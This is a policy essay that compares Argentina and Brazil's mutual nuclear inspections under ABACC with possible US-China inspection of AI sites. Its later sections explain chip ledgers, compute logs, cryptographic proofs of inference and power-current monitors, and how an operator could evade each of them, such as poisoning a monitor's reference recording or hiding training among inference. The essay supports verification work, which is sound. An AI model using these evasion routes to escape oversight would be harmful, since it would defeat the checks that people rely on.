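The founders of ABACC first had something like Euratom in mind, according to Marzo, but they built a system with one more layer. Under Euratom, operators deal directly with the European Commission. In Argentina and Brazil, a national authority stands between the operator and ABACC, and the IAEA is involved as well. Marzo found the number of connections complicated but said they worked. They also required more national staff. Brazil's safeguards division grew from six people to 12 or 14.

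The two governments kept their national authorities, so they could accept inspection without handing over control of their nuclear industries. Gonzalez and colleagues insist that ABACC is not a "binational safeguards authority", since its task is to verify what the two countries do. But this arrangement gives ABACC much less power than Euratom when a government refuses to cooperate.

| | Euratom | ABACC |
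|---|---|---|
| Who employs the inspectors | The European Commission | Employers in each country's nuclear industry; ABACC calls inspectors up for each mission |
| Power over operators | Direct: operators report to the Commission, which can penalise them | Inspectors enter plants, but the national authorities supervise operators and send the reports |
| Military sites | Exempts material in defence use | Covers all nuclear material, including material on military bases |
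| Courts | The President of the Court of Justice can order access within three days | Unresolved problems go to ABACC's Commission and the two governments |
| Sanctions | Warnings, loss of benefits, outside administration and removal of material | The government at fault must put matters right |
| National authorities | Members need not have a safeguards authority of their own | Both countries keep one, with duties under the common system |

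## Did mutual inspection bring Argentina and Brazil under global rules?

Argentina and Brazil had condemned the NPT as unfair for two decades, yet both joined the treaty within about seven years of creating ABACC. Inspecting each other may have led them to accept global inspection, but the order of events alone doesn't show that it did. The cause matters for AI because a plan to begin with American and Chinese inspectors at AI sites might depend on the same progression.

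| Step | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the agreement creating ABACC | July 1991 | July 1991 |
| Signed the Quadripartite Agreement with the IAEA | December 1991 | December 1991 |
| Tlatelolco treaty in force | January 1994 | May 1994 |
| Quadripartite Agreement in force | March 1994 | March 1994 |
| Joined the NPT | February 1995 | September 1998 |

The Tlatelolco treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. Brazil ratified it in 1968, but on conditions that kept it from taking effect there, and Argentina had never ratified it. In 1992, before committing themselves to the treaty, the two countries and Chile obtained amendments that left special inspections under it to the IAEA alone.

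### An instruction that surprised the technicians

Marco Marzo, who helped to draft the common accounting system, said in the talk that ISIS published that the two governments asked for it in July 1990. The technicians met five or six times that year. Until November, nobody mentioned international safeguards to them, and they planned a purely bilateral system.

Argentina and Brazil began inspecting each other informally in 1991, before they had a treaty. Marzo recalled that the technicians were "very surprised" when their governments then asked them to negotiate with the IAEA as well. The four parties signed the Quadripartite Agreement in Vienna on 13 December 1991, less than five months after the agreement that created ABACC.

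Contrary to this account, the presidents turned to the IAEA before either country had inspected anything in the other. According to Nuclear Engineering International, their declaration of November 1990 promised mutual inspection, but also promised to start negotiating a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA and to work towards bringing the Tlatelolco treaty fully into force. The technicians apparently learned of the decision only after their presidents had announced it.

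Mutual inspection therefore can't have caused the decision to seek an agreement with the IAEA, but it probably helped the two governments carry out that decision. Marzo (2025) says the agreement was easier to approve because it rests on the common system, so the IAEA has to take account of ABACC's findings. Politicians who disliked foreign inspectors could see the IAEA as joining a system their own countries had built.

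Slow ratification by Brazil's Congress also helped, because ABACC was not ready in 1991. Its inspectors spent 28 person-days inside plants in 1992, 106 in 1993 and 562 in 1994, the year the IAEA arrived. If the Quadripartite Agreement had taken effect at once, ABACC would have had almost no findings for the IAEA to take into account, and the IAEA might have set the working methods alone.

### The same inspections, different dates

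The 1990 declaration did not commit Argentina and Brazil to joining the NPT, so whether inspection led them to join is a separate question. Inspection had more time to influence this decision. ABACC had carried out well over a hundred inspections by the time Argentina joined in February 1995, and it had been at full strength for several years when Brazil joined in September 1998. Each country could have become confident that the other was hiding nothing, and therefore felt safe giving up the nuclear option for good.

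The inspections and the treaty could instead both have followed from the political change of 1989 and 1990, when new presidents with more authority over the armed forces sought foreign investment and technology. Costa, in a University of Brasília dissertation on the two countries' nuclear diplomacy, tends towards this explanation. He describes the 1980s as a period of building confidence between the neighbours and the 1990s as one of building credibility and trade, marked by NPT membership. On this account, the two countries joined the NPT to gain credibility abroad.

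The dates give some support to this second explanation. Brazil joined the NPT three and a half years after Argentina, even though ABACC inspected both countries under the same rules, so a difference in mutual inspection cannot explain the gap. Domestic politics is a better explanation. Argentina under Carlos Menem sought close alignment with the United States, while Brazilian diplomats were slower to drop their objections to the treaty.

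Other countries also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without being inspected by a neighbour. South Africa joined in July 1991, as apartheid was ending, and Chile in May 1995, five years after its return to civilian rule. The comparisons are imperfect, because South Africa had built bombs and dismantled them, and Chile had little nuclear industry to inspect. But they show that political change could be enough to bring a country into the treaty.

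Government documents could show more clearly than the timing of events whether mutual inspection led Argentina and Brazil to accept global rules. The most useful would be cabinet papers from 1990 showing why the presidents tied mutual inspection to talks with the IAEA. If ministers wrote that foreign suppliers would accept nothing less, outside pressure explains both the inspections and the talks. Records from 1997 and 1998 could show whether Brazilian ministers and legislators cited what ABACC had found in Argentina as a reason to join the NPT, or mentioned ABACC only as proof of Brazil's own good conduct. The clearest test would be a pair of rivals that inspected each other without any wider change in their politics, but no such pair has existed.

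On the present evidence, mutual inspection did more to make accession easier than to make either government want it. The Quadripartite Agreement already covered all nuclear material in both countries, and Marzo remarked in the mid-1990s that it "overshadowed" their treaty commitments. The IAEA began checking their opening stocks in June 1994 and had practically finished the measurements by March 1995. Argentina therefore joined the NPT just as the agency was completing the count that membership would have required. By then, joining required giving up a principle but very little secrecy.

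### The protocol that neither country has signed

Argentina and Brazil's accession did not include the Additional Protocol, which helps the IAEA look for undeclared activity. By 30 June 2025, 138 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had brought such a protocol into force (IAEA 2025). They include Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, which enrich uranium but have no nuclear weapons.

Argentina is missing from the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), which lists every country that has concluded an Additional Protocol. The agency's legal record for Argentina, updated in early 2026, shows the Quadripartite Agreement but no Additional Protocol. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks states' positions on nuclear weapons, urges Argentina to conclude one. Brazil has not signed one either, as *O Caleidoscópio Nuclear do Brasil*, a Carnegie Endowment for International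 Peace study of the country's nuclear programme, points out.

Brazil has been the more outspoken of the two. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out any extension of its NPT obligations until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on disarmament. An undated Brazilian paper in the archive of the country's Senate gives two further reasons: Brazil wants to protect technological and commercial secrets, and it thinks every state should accept a comprehensive agreement before anyone asks for more from those that already have. The paper recommends watching the IAEA's new safeguards measures closely and acting to stop any that could harm Brazil's interests.

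Kassenova thinks Argentina and Brazil worry that rich countries' efforts against proliferation will restrict developing countries' access to nuclear technology, as American export controls did in the 1970s and 1980s. She thinks this concerns both countries more than slow disarmament does.

Argentina and Brazil have been cautious about more than the protocol. When the IAEA began explaining in 2012 how it would assess each country as a whole, they were among several governments that objected. Brazil asked how the agency would use information from third parties, and thought factors such as a country's "level of cooperation" invited subjective judgements. Its concerns eased after the IAEA confirmed that the method would create no new obligations and would not substitute for the protocol.

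### An exception for two countries

In 2011 the two countries won formal recognition for their own system. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, was tightening its guidelines on enrichment and reprocessing technology. Until then it had only asked members to show restraint in exporting this technology. The draft guidelines would have limited such exports to countries with an Additional Protocol.

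Argentina and Brazil both belong to the group, which decides by consensus, and they insisted that it treat ABACC's safeguards as sufficient. The final wording lets a supplier export to a country that has a protocol. "Pending this", a supplier may also export to a country that applies a suitable safeguards agreement with the IAEA, including a regional accounting arrangement approved by the agency's Board of Governors. Only ABACC's two members had such an arrangement but no protocol, since Euratom's members without nuclear weapons had accepted a protocol in 2004.

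The parties have interpreted those two words differently ever since. Brazil's foreign ministry said the group now recognised ABACC as "an alternative criterion to the Additional Protocol". The group's chairman at the time, Piet de Klerk, said the protocol was the norm for sensitive exports. Kassenova finds that other analysts agree with him and take "pending" to mean that Argentina and Brazil should eventually sign the protocol.

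The analysts have the better reading of the text, but the text sets no deadline. Fifteen years later neither country has signed a protocol, and an arrangement described as interim has become permanent in practice. The commercial value of the recognition may be modest, because both countries developed enrichment technology themselves when nobody would sell it to them. The recognition was more useful to them in explaining why they have no protocol.

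### Shield or safeguard?

Critics can make a fairly strong case that ABACC now protects Argentina and Brazil from stricter checks. Its founders wanted a buffer between the two countries and the IAEA, partly to protect them from outside pressure. When other countries began adopting the Additional Protocol in the late 1990s, Argentina and Brazil could point to an inspectorate that most of those countries lacked.

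The two governments reply that they already accept more inspection than most. Brazil told the 2015 NPT review conference in a report that both ABACC and the IAEA verify all its nuclear material. The inspectors also enter military sites, which the standard agreement does not explicitly require. *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) calls ABACC's inspection model strict.

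That reply is convincing about declared material, but checking the declared stock a second time adds little to the search for an undeclared plant. The IAEA's annual conclusions reflect this difference. For a country with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the agency concludes that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. It can extend that conclusion to all nuclear material only where an additional protocol is in force and it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

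ABACC can partly make up for this through its inspectors' knowledge of each other's industries and voluntary access, such as the visit to Argentina's unfinished reprocessing plant. Neither gives the IAEA a right of access. A government with something to hide could refuse a voluntary visit, and other countries would learn less from that refusal than from a breach of a legal duty.

It is harder to show that ABACC caused the refusal. Egypt has also declined to sign a protocol, though it has no regional inspectorate, and Euratom's members signed despite having one. Brazil's stated reasons of secrecy, fairness and disarmament would all have existed without ABACC. ABACC did supply an argument that other governments were willing to accept, at least in 2011.

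Other countries may now obtain exemptions without building anything like ABACC. In November 2026 Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who heads the IAEA, described the inspection terms in a planned nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia as "very satisfactory", although they do not include the protocol. Petronotícias' *Agência atômica aprova acordo nuclear entre Estados Unidos e Arábia Saudita* reports that inspectors could arrive at two hours' notice, but only at nuclear facilities. There is no evidence that the Saudis modelled their terms on ABACC's. Still, Argentina and Brazil will find it harder to argue that their exemption rests on unusual openness if a country without a regional inspectorate also gets one.

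### Screens around the centrifuges

The limits of double verification had already caused a dispute in 2004 over a new enrichment plant in Resende, a city between Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo. Brazil screened off the centrifuges and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them, because it regarded the design as a trade secret. The agency needed to be sure that no hidden pipe could carry uranium away or let the plant enrich it further than declared. Some foreign critics suspected that Brazil was hiding where the design had come from.

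Brazil and the IAEA settled late that year. Brazil's membership of ABACC had not prevented the dispute over access. Under the settlement, the centrifuges stayed largely out of sight, but inspectors could examine the pipes and valves around them and measure the uranium going in and coming out. This is a reasonable compromise because the risk comes from the uranium, which inspectors could track without learning the secrets of the centrifuges. Relations at the plant have since become routine, and in December 2025 six inspectors each from ABACC and the IAEA trained there together, according to ABACC (2025).

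### Fuel that goes to sea

Brazil's nuclear-powered submarine is a harder case, and it is still unresolved. The navy has been working on one since the late 1970s. The vessel, the *Álvaro Alberto*, is to carry conventional weapons. The NPT allows such a submarine because it forbids nuclear explosives but not nuclear engines. But no NPT member outside the five nuclear-weapon states has ever had one.

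Brazilian plants that ABACC and the IAEA already inspect will make the submarine's fuel, so the early stages present no new problem. Inspection becomes difficult once the fuel is in the reactor. Inspectors can return to a power station to check the seal on its core, but they cannot reach a submarine at sea, as International Business Times noted when the talks began. Even in port, a foreign navy could learn something about the vessel's performance from a close inspection of its fuel or reactor.

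The fuel on board a submarine would be listed in the accounts, but nobody could measure it. A government could say that the uranium was at sea when it had gone to a secret plant, and inspectors might not find out until the submarine returned. Brazil plans to use low-enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared state would need three months to a year to turn this into bomb components. That is a long time by safeguards standards, but fuel can stay in a naval reactor for years.

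Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement covers this case and any other nuclear-powered vehicle. It requires Brazil to state that the use breaks none of its earlier safeguards promises and that the material will not go into a nuclear weapon while the special procedures apply. Brazil and the IAEA must then agree on those procedures and when they begin and end. Brazil must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, and ordinary safeguards resume once the uranium goes back to any other use. The arrangement may not require Brazil to reveal classified knowledge.

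As written, these terms are somewhat tighter than the equivalent clause in INFCIRC/153, which lets a state remove material for a permitted military use from safeguards entirely. Both leave hard questions of detail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (2017) treats several of them separately, including when fuel leaves routine safeguards, how much information the state must give, and how routine safeguards resume. Canada considered buying nuclear submarines in the 1980s but dropped the plan, so negotiators have no finished arrangement to copy.

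The IAEA director general's report *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) describes the talks so far. Brazil announced in December 2021 that it wanted to begin them, and submitted a proposal on 25 May 2022. That autumn IAEA officials visited the plants concerned and presented their own outline, designed to protect sensitive information. The IAEA, ABACC and Brazil met four more times between May 2023 and November 2024.

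Most of the practical work so far concerns a land-based prototype of the reactor. Brazil supplied updated design information for it in September 2024, and inspectors compared the building with the design, using a new procedure that the three parties had worked out to protect secrets as construction advances. The IAEA has not published the measures it proposes for the fuel. One possibility would be to measure the fuel before it enters the reactor, seal the reactor compartment, and check the seal and the fuel when the submarine comes in for maintenance.

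The missing protocol matters more here than at an ordinary plant. Anyone who diverted low-enriched naval fuel would need somewhere to enrich it further, and the protocol is the IAEA's main tool for finding such a place. Australia, which also plans to acquire nuclear submarines, has had a protocol in force since 1997. Even if inspectors can't see the fuel in an Australian submarine, they can look for a hidden enrichment plant on land, which they have fewer rights to do in Brazil.

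In 2024, news reports during a visit by the French president suggested that France would keep helping Brazil with its nuclear submarines. The IAEA wrote to France for details, citing France's Additional Protocol, but it could not ask Brazil in the same way because it had no such protocol with Brazil. France answered five months later that it had cooperated on the conventional parts of the submarines since 2008, and that it would go on reporting anything its protocol covered.

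Other governments are watching because the terms will probably guide later cases. Maia and Albuquerque (2024), in *Aplicação de procedimentos especiais de salvaguardas no Complexo de Manutenção Especializada*, a Brazilian naval journal article, expect the arrangement to set a precedent for other countries without nuclear weapons. Once the negotiators finish, the director general will send the text to the Board of Governors for "appropriate action", which doesn't specify how far the Board could change it. Australia supports this route. *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, a statement by the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, opposes any parallel process among governments, arguing that it would expose safeguards to political influence. Australia has an interest in the outcome because its own submarines will need an arrangement too.

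Speaking for Japan in November 2025, Shimizu said that the technical discussions with Brazil had accelerated and encouraged all states to conclude an Additional Protocol (*Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, 2025). In 2026 the European Union, commenting on the IAEA's safeguards report for 2025, noted only that consultations with countries planning naval reactors had continued. Four years after Brazil's proposal, the parties had not announced an arrangement.

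Brazil's navy is also short of money. The submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late, and the navy says it needs another $194 million a year (Petrov 2026, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*). The delay gives the negotiators more time to agree on terms for the submarine, but they will need terms for the prototype on land before anyone loads its first fuel.

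## What would American and Chinese inspectors check at an AI site?

There is still no agreement on how to inspect the fuel in Brazil's submarine, but inspectors would be looking for uranium, which they can weigh. AI has no equivalent. Before American and Chinese inspectors visited each other's AI sites, the two governments would have to decide what each side declares and what a visit could confirm.

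Researchers from both countries have begun to work on this together. In November, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by twelve American, Chinese and other authors. The paper discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, an inspector could check the claim that a building holds 100,000 chips of a certain type, but "we develop AI safely" is too vague. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives another example of a concrete claim, that a particular set of chips does only inference (running a finished model to answer requests) and no training.

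### Looking for a substitute for uranium

Five things at an AI site could play the role that uranium and plutonium play in nuclear inspections. The comparison below is an inference from how inspectors treat those materials.

| | Can inspectors count it? | Can they seal it? | Can someone copy it? | Can someone hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, by serial number | Yes, inside a server or rack | No, a factory has to make each one | Yes, in modest numbers |
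| Data centres | Yes | Partly, because power and data must still flow | Only by building another | A large one with difficulty, a small one more easily |
| Training runs | Only from records or measurements | No, but they can seal the records | Yes, with the same code, data and enough chips | Yes, among other work on declared chips |
| Model weights | No, they can never be sure of finding every copy | No, a seal on one drive has no effect on other copies | Yes, exactly and within minutes | Yes, on a portable drive |
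| Safety procedures | They can count tests and documents | No | Yes, on paper | Staff can ignore them once the inspectors have left |

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the product governments would worry about most and the hardest to account for. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). At one byte each, they would take up about 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and could be sent abroad in under six minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second.

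Copying a model leaves the original in place, so a ledger of model weights would still balance after a theft. Inspectors could take a cryptographic fingerprint of a file and later confirm that the file had not changed. But they could not find out how many other copies existed, so watching a government delete a model would not prove that no copies remained.

The nuclear analogy partly holds for chips. Each chip is a manufactured object that can be in only one place at a time, so a ledger of chips should balance exactly, like one for sealed fuel assemblies. Inspectors could start the ledger at the chip factory, much as Euratom's accounts begin with ore. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes visits to chip factories among its ten methods, so that inspectors know how many chips exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature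 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to enforce the limit.

The analogy between chips and uranium is still only partial, because misusing a chip does not change it. An inspector with a radiation detector can tell uranium enriched to 60 per cent from ordinary reactor fuel, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has only answered customers' questions.

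Using a model also takes far fewer chips than training one. In the test that Pogorelec describes, Llama 4 Maverick ran on eight. Counting chips therefore works better for limiting the training of new frontier models than for limiting the use of a stolen one. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that more of a model's ability now comes from what happens after training, such as extra computation while it works on an answer. Developers can also compress models to run on consumer hardware. Both trends reduce what inspectors could learn by counting chips at large sites.

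Safety procedures are closer to the purpose of an agreement, but an inspector can learn little from a written policy about what staff do. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong wants developers to test a model's most dangerous abilities before release, using tests that others can repeat. A repeatable test suits inspection better than a policy because inspectors can run it themselves. They would still need to know that the model they tested was the one the company was using.

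### Oversight: people and records

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Oversight relies mainly on people with access to a site, its staff and its records. It is the closest of the three to an ABACC inspection.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could interview an AI developer's staff, audit its documents and training records, and perhaps review its code. Inspectors at a data centre could check its size and hardware, but they couldn't tell what the machines were computing by looking at them. According to the paper, inspectors could probably detect a forbidden training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity.

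Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe what such records might contain. Their plan is for companies that have agreed to spend less of their compute on making AI more capable, but inspectors from another country would need much the same information. It has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips. For research, the entry gives the owner, type of chip, hours, code and datasets, and any other jobs that this one started.
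2. The company converts different chips into a common unit. It sorts the work into "capabilities" and everything else, using both AI and human reviewers, and estimates how much compute stood idle.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. It picks these at random, in proportion to the compute they used.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

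If disguised capabilities research takes up 10 per cent of the compute from which the company draws its sample, the chance that none of the 30 descriptions covers it is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. If it takes up only 1 per cent, the chance rises to 74 per cent. However, a project of that size that ran all year would be subject to 26 samples and would almost certainly appear in at least one. Someone would still have to recognise that the company's description of it was misleading.

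Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent, but they base this estimate on possible ways of cheating, and no trial has confirmed it. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 6 per cent error is equivalent to the compute of 6,000 chips.

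Inspectors could begin with interviews and audits because these need no new technology. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, also recommends protecting whistleblowers and warns that developers' reports about themselves are no substitute for outside oversight. But outside oversight also reveals the most about a company, because anyone who read its logs in full would see its code, its datasets and the direction of its research.

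### Proof: checking a computation without seeing it

A cryptographic proof lets someone check a claim about a computation without repeating the computation or seeing its secret inputs. Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. This is right in principle, and recent work shows how much computation such proofs require.

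Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. It proves that one specific model produced one specific reply. Pogorelec gives the figures for Llama 4 Maverick:

1. The provider makes a commitment to the model, a piece of data that fixes the weights without revealing them. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
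2. The checker downloads the commitment, which is 6.5 megabytes.
3. The provider generates a proof for a reply. For a request of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words, the proof is about 19 megabytes.
4. The checker runs a program that accepts or rejects the proof in about 17 seconds.

The team proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that the protocol is sound, meaning that a false claim should not pass. Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the protocol in Lean and the working code match exactly, so people have to compare them by hand. A foreign inspectorate would probably want its own experts to make the comparison and write their own checking program.

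The greater difficulty is that generating proofs took about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model, and 94 times under the heaviest load. If 100,000 chips were answering requests, proving every reply would take more than seven million chips. Proving one reply in a thousand would add only about 7 per cent to the computing needed. The provider would have to record all its replies before learning which ones it must prove. Otherwise, it could use the approved model for those alone.

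These proofs also cover only the work that the operator submits. A site could prove every reply in the sample while training a forbidden model on other racks. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, therefore pairs such checks with separate measures to account for undeclared computation. An alternative to a proof is to recompute a sample of the declared work and compare the results. This avoids the computation needed to produce a proof, but whoever does it needs the model, so the two countries would have to trust a machine or an institution to hold it.

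Lui warns against putting most of the effort into verifying inference alone. Verifying only inference would suit an agreement to stop all training, but an agreement that allowed training up to a limit would also need a way to verify training runs, which is arguably harder. FlashProve does not attempt to verify training. It works on a large model, but it is still a prototype for checking one narrow claim.

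### Infrastructure: cameras, gates and electric current

Infrastructure-based verification relies on a site's chips, power supply, network and building, and on devices attached to them. It resembles nuclear inspectors' use of seals and cameras between visits.

The simplest check would be joint monitoring of a data centre's perimeter and entrances, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates as highly feasible and less than two years away. Existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both countries could monitor them. Inside, foreign inspectors would more likely install their own cameras, pointed at the chips, to make sure that nobody added, removed or altered any. These cameras would reveal little about a company's work, but they also wouldn't show inspectors what the chips were computing.

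Measuring electric current may help inspectors check declared AI workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU, the kind of chip used for most AI work. The sensor was a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and measures the current from outside. The chip was sometimes idle, sometimes running a model and sometimes training one.

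Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to the idle and inference recordings alone. The model learned what permitted work looked like and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In one, the chip switched between training and declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 such episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

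It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip at a site of 100,000 had such a sensor and the same rate held, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, and a real system could ignore brief alarms or measure whole racks. But it would still need a much lower false alarm rate than the experiment's for inspectors to investigate every alarm.

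The reference recording is the other weak point. When Kimpson left idle periods out of it, the monitor signalled an alarm for nearly all of the chip's idle time, which made the omission obvious. But if the operator secretly trained a model while making the recording, the monitor could treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would have to control the first recording, much as the IAEA checked Argentina's and Brazil's opening stocks for itself.

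Research of this sort has grown quickly. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May on how outsiders can obtain evidence about AI without full access to weights or infrastructure. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance*, from July 2025, countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Some agreements could use existing hardware, while others would need major investment.

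The tools are still not ready for a treaty. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, concludes in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that an agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres run again.

Ansari's review rates 20 methods of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on AI models in use. It finds that none is adequate against a highly capable state that is running the AI itself, although 15 already have a commercial technical basis. The United States and China are both such states, so a tool that is good enough for a regulator checking a cooperative company may not be good enough for the two countries to check each other.

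### A visit to a site with 100,000 chips

This example is hypothetical, since no such inspection has taken place. A company has declared 100,000 chips at one site and listed the type, serial number and position of each. Under an agreement like ABACC's, two inspectors from the other country arrive at short notice. They cannot check every chip, so a computer picks a random sample after they arrive.

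Inspectors confirm that each chip on the list is there and matches its entry, and that nobody has tampered with its seal or monitoring device. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes roughly this kind of inspection, but only for the largest clusters. Inspectors would check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering, which would help protect trade secrets.

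How many chips must they check? Let N be the number of declared chips, d the number falsely declared and n the number checked. Any one false chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. All of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N) to the power of d. If the inspectors accept a chance β of missing them all, they can set this expression equal to β and solve for n:

$$n \approx N\left(1-\beta^{1/d}\right)$$

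With β at 5 per cent, the answer depends heavily on how much cheating they want to be able to detect. The last column below shows how long the false chips would take to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, assuming each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Wasil and colleagues give 10²⁵ operations as the approximate scale of the most powerful models in 2024.

| Falsely declared chips | Checks needed | Time for those chips to finish the run |
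|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | about 60 | 58 days |
| 500 | about 600 | 19 months |
| 50 | about 5,800 | 16 years |

Two inspectors could do 60 checks in a day or two. If each check took ten minutes, 5,800 would take about 120 working days, more than a fifth of the time ABACC's inspectors spent inside all their plants in 2024. But 50 chips would be of little use for a run of this size. The sensible approach is to choose a number of chips that would matter, as the IAEA does with its 8 kg of plutonium, and design the sample around that number.

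The two countries would have to revise that number often, because faster chips and better training methods keep reducing how many chips a dangerous run needs, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes slowly. Each revision would require more checks.

A cheater might instead spread 5,000 false chips across 100 sites of the same size, with 50 at each. Sixty checks at one site would then have only a 3 per cent chance of finding any. But if inspectors made 60 checks at each of the 100 sites, their overall chance would again be about 95 per cent. Spreading the chips out helps the cheater only if inspectors skip some sites, though it raises the inspectors' total to 6,000 checks.

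Sampling whole racks can also mislead the inspectors. If each rack holds 72 chips, checking every chip in one may look like 72 checks, but the operator could put all 5,000 false chips into 70 of the roughly 1,400 racks. Inspectors who sampled whole racks would have to open nearly 60 of them, so it would be better to pick individual chips from all over the site.

The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a false chip. If inspectors missed half of the forged serial numbers and well-repaired seals, they would need about twice as many checks. Honest lists will also contain mistakes, because a large site always has broken chips, spares and new racks that are not yet in use. If 1 per cent of the entries were out of date, 60 checks would turn up at least one mistake about 45 per cent of the time. Inspectors could not treat every mismatch as cheating, and an operator caught cheating could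 blame bad record-keeping, an explanation that Advanced Nuclear Fuels could give honestly at Lingen.

Short-notice inspections would work better for checking chips than for checking files, because no one could reinstall thousands of chips in two hours, which is how long inspectors may have to wait at the gate at Iperó.

### Data centres that nobody declared

A perfect sample of a declared site reveals nothing about an undeclared one. Inspectors would have to look for outside signs, as they do with hidden enrichment plants. Wasil and colleagues describe five sources that a government could use without permission from the country it suspects, and ways to evade each of them:

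| Source | What it might show | How a government could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Buildings, cooling equipment and heat | Build underground or release the heat into a large body of water |
| Energy data | Heavy, unexplained use of electricity | Disguise the consumption or build inside a power station |
| Customs records | More chips entering a region than its declared sites need | Make chips at home or use older ones |
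| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of AI hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | What insiders know | Keep the project small and secret |

Large sites are easier to detect by their power use than small ones. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its cooling and supporting equipment, a site with 100,000 chips uses 140 megawatts and is hard to overlook. A site with 5,000 chips uses 7 megawatts and could be mistaken for a factory. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that energy data may reveal only large violations, and that an adversary could divide its compute among several small sites.

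A complete ledger of chips would give inspectors a better lead. If the factories had made a million chips and inspectors could account for only 950,000, they would know that 50,000 were somewhere else, even without a satellite picture. This is the main reason to begin at the factory. But the factories sold many chips before any agreement existed, and inspectors would have to trace those chips through sales records. Smuggling and faulty records would leave gaps, so the first inventory would probably be the hardest part of the system.

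### Rented compute and the purpose of a computation

A company can also train a model on chips it rents in a third country. Uranium enriched abroad has to be brought home by ship or aircraft, so border officials can look for it, but a model's weights can be sent home over a cable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that countries may want to jointly monitor the network traffic of data centres, partly to stop improper transfers of weights. Such monitoring would help only at sites the countries already watched.

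Dean and Larsen count the use of external compute among the forms of cheating that worry them most, because it can happen without anyone telling an outright lie. They want companies to state explicitly that they do not use it. Inspectors could compare that statement with payments to cloud providers and with the providers' customer records, but those records would often be in countries outside a bilateral agreement. ABACC's two members never faced quite this problem, because neither could enrich uranium by renting someone else's centrifuges.

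The purpose of a computation would be the hardest thing for inspectors to check. They might establish that a declared set of chips spent a week training a model without learning whether the model was meant to design medicines or cyberattacks. Dean and Larsen try to separate research that makes AI more capable from other research, and admit that the distinction is hard to define precisely. They count work that improves both safety and capabilities as capabilities work, which closes one loophole but would also restrict some useful safety research.

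Even the line between inference and training is unclear, because inference can be a step in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the developer then trains it on the results. A site could truthfully declare that it ran only inference and send the results elsewhere for training. Kimpson's sensor might detect only permitted work, and a proof like FlashProve's would correctly show that the declared model had produced every attempt. Inspectors would have to follow the data to its next use, read the code or talk to the people who wrote it to find out what the attempts were for.

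## Could the United States and China accept each other's inspectors?

In December 2014 Christopher Dunlap interviewed ABACC's two planning directors, Sonia Fernández Moreno of Argentina and Orpet Peixoto of Brazil. He reports that they thought three conditions had made the agency possible: compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and willingness to accept strict inspection. Peixoto believed that parts of the system could work even in the Middle East, but Fernández doubted that it would take hold outside South America.

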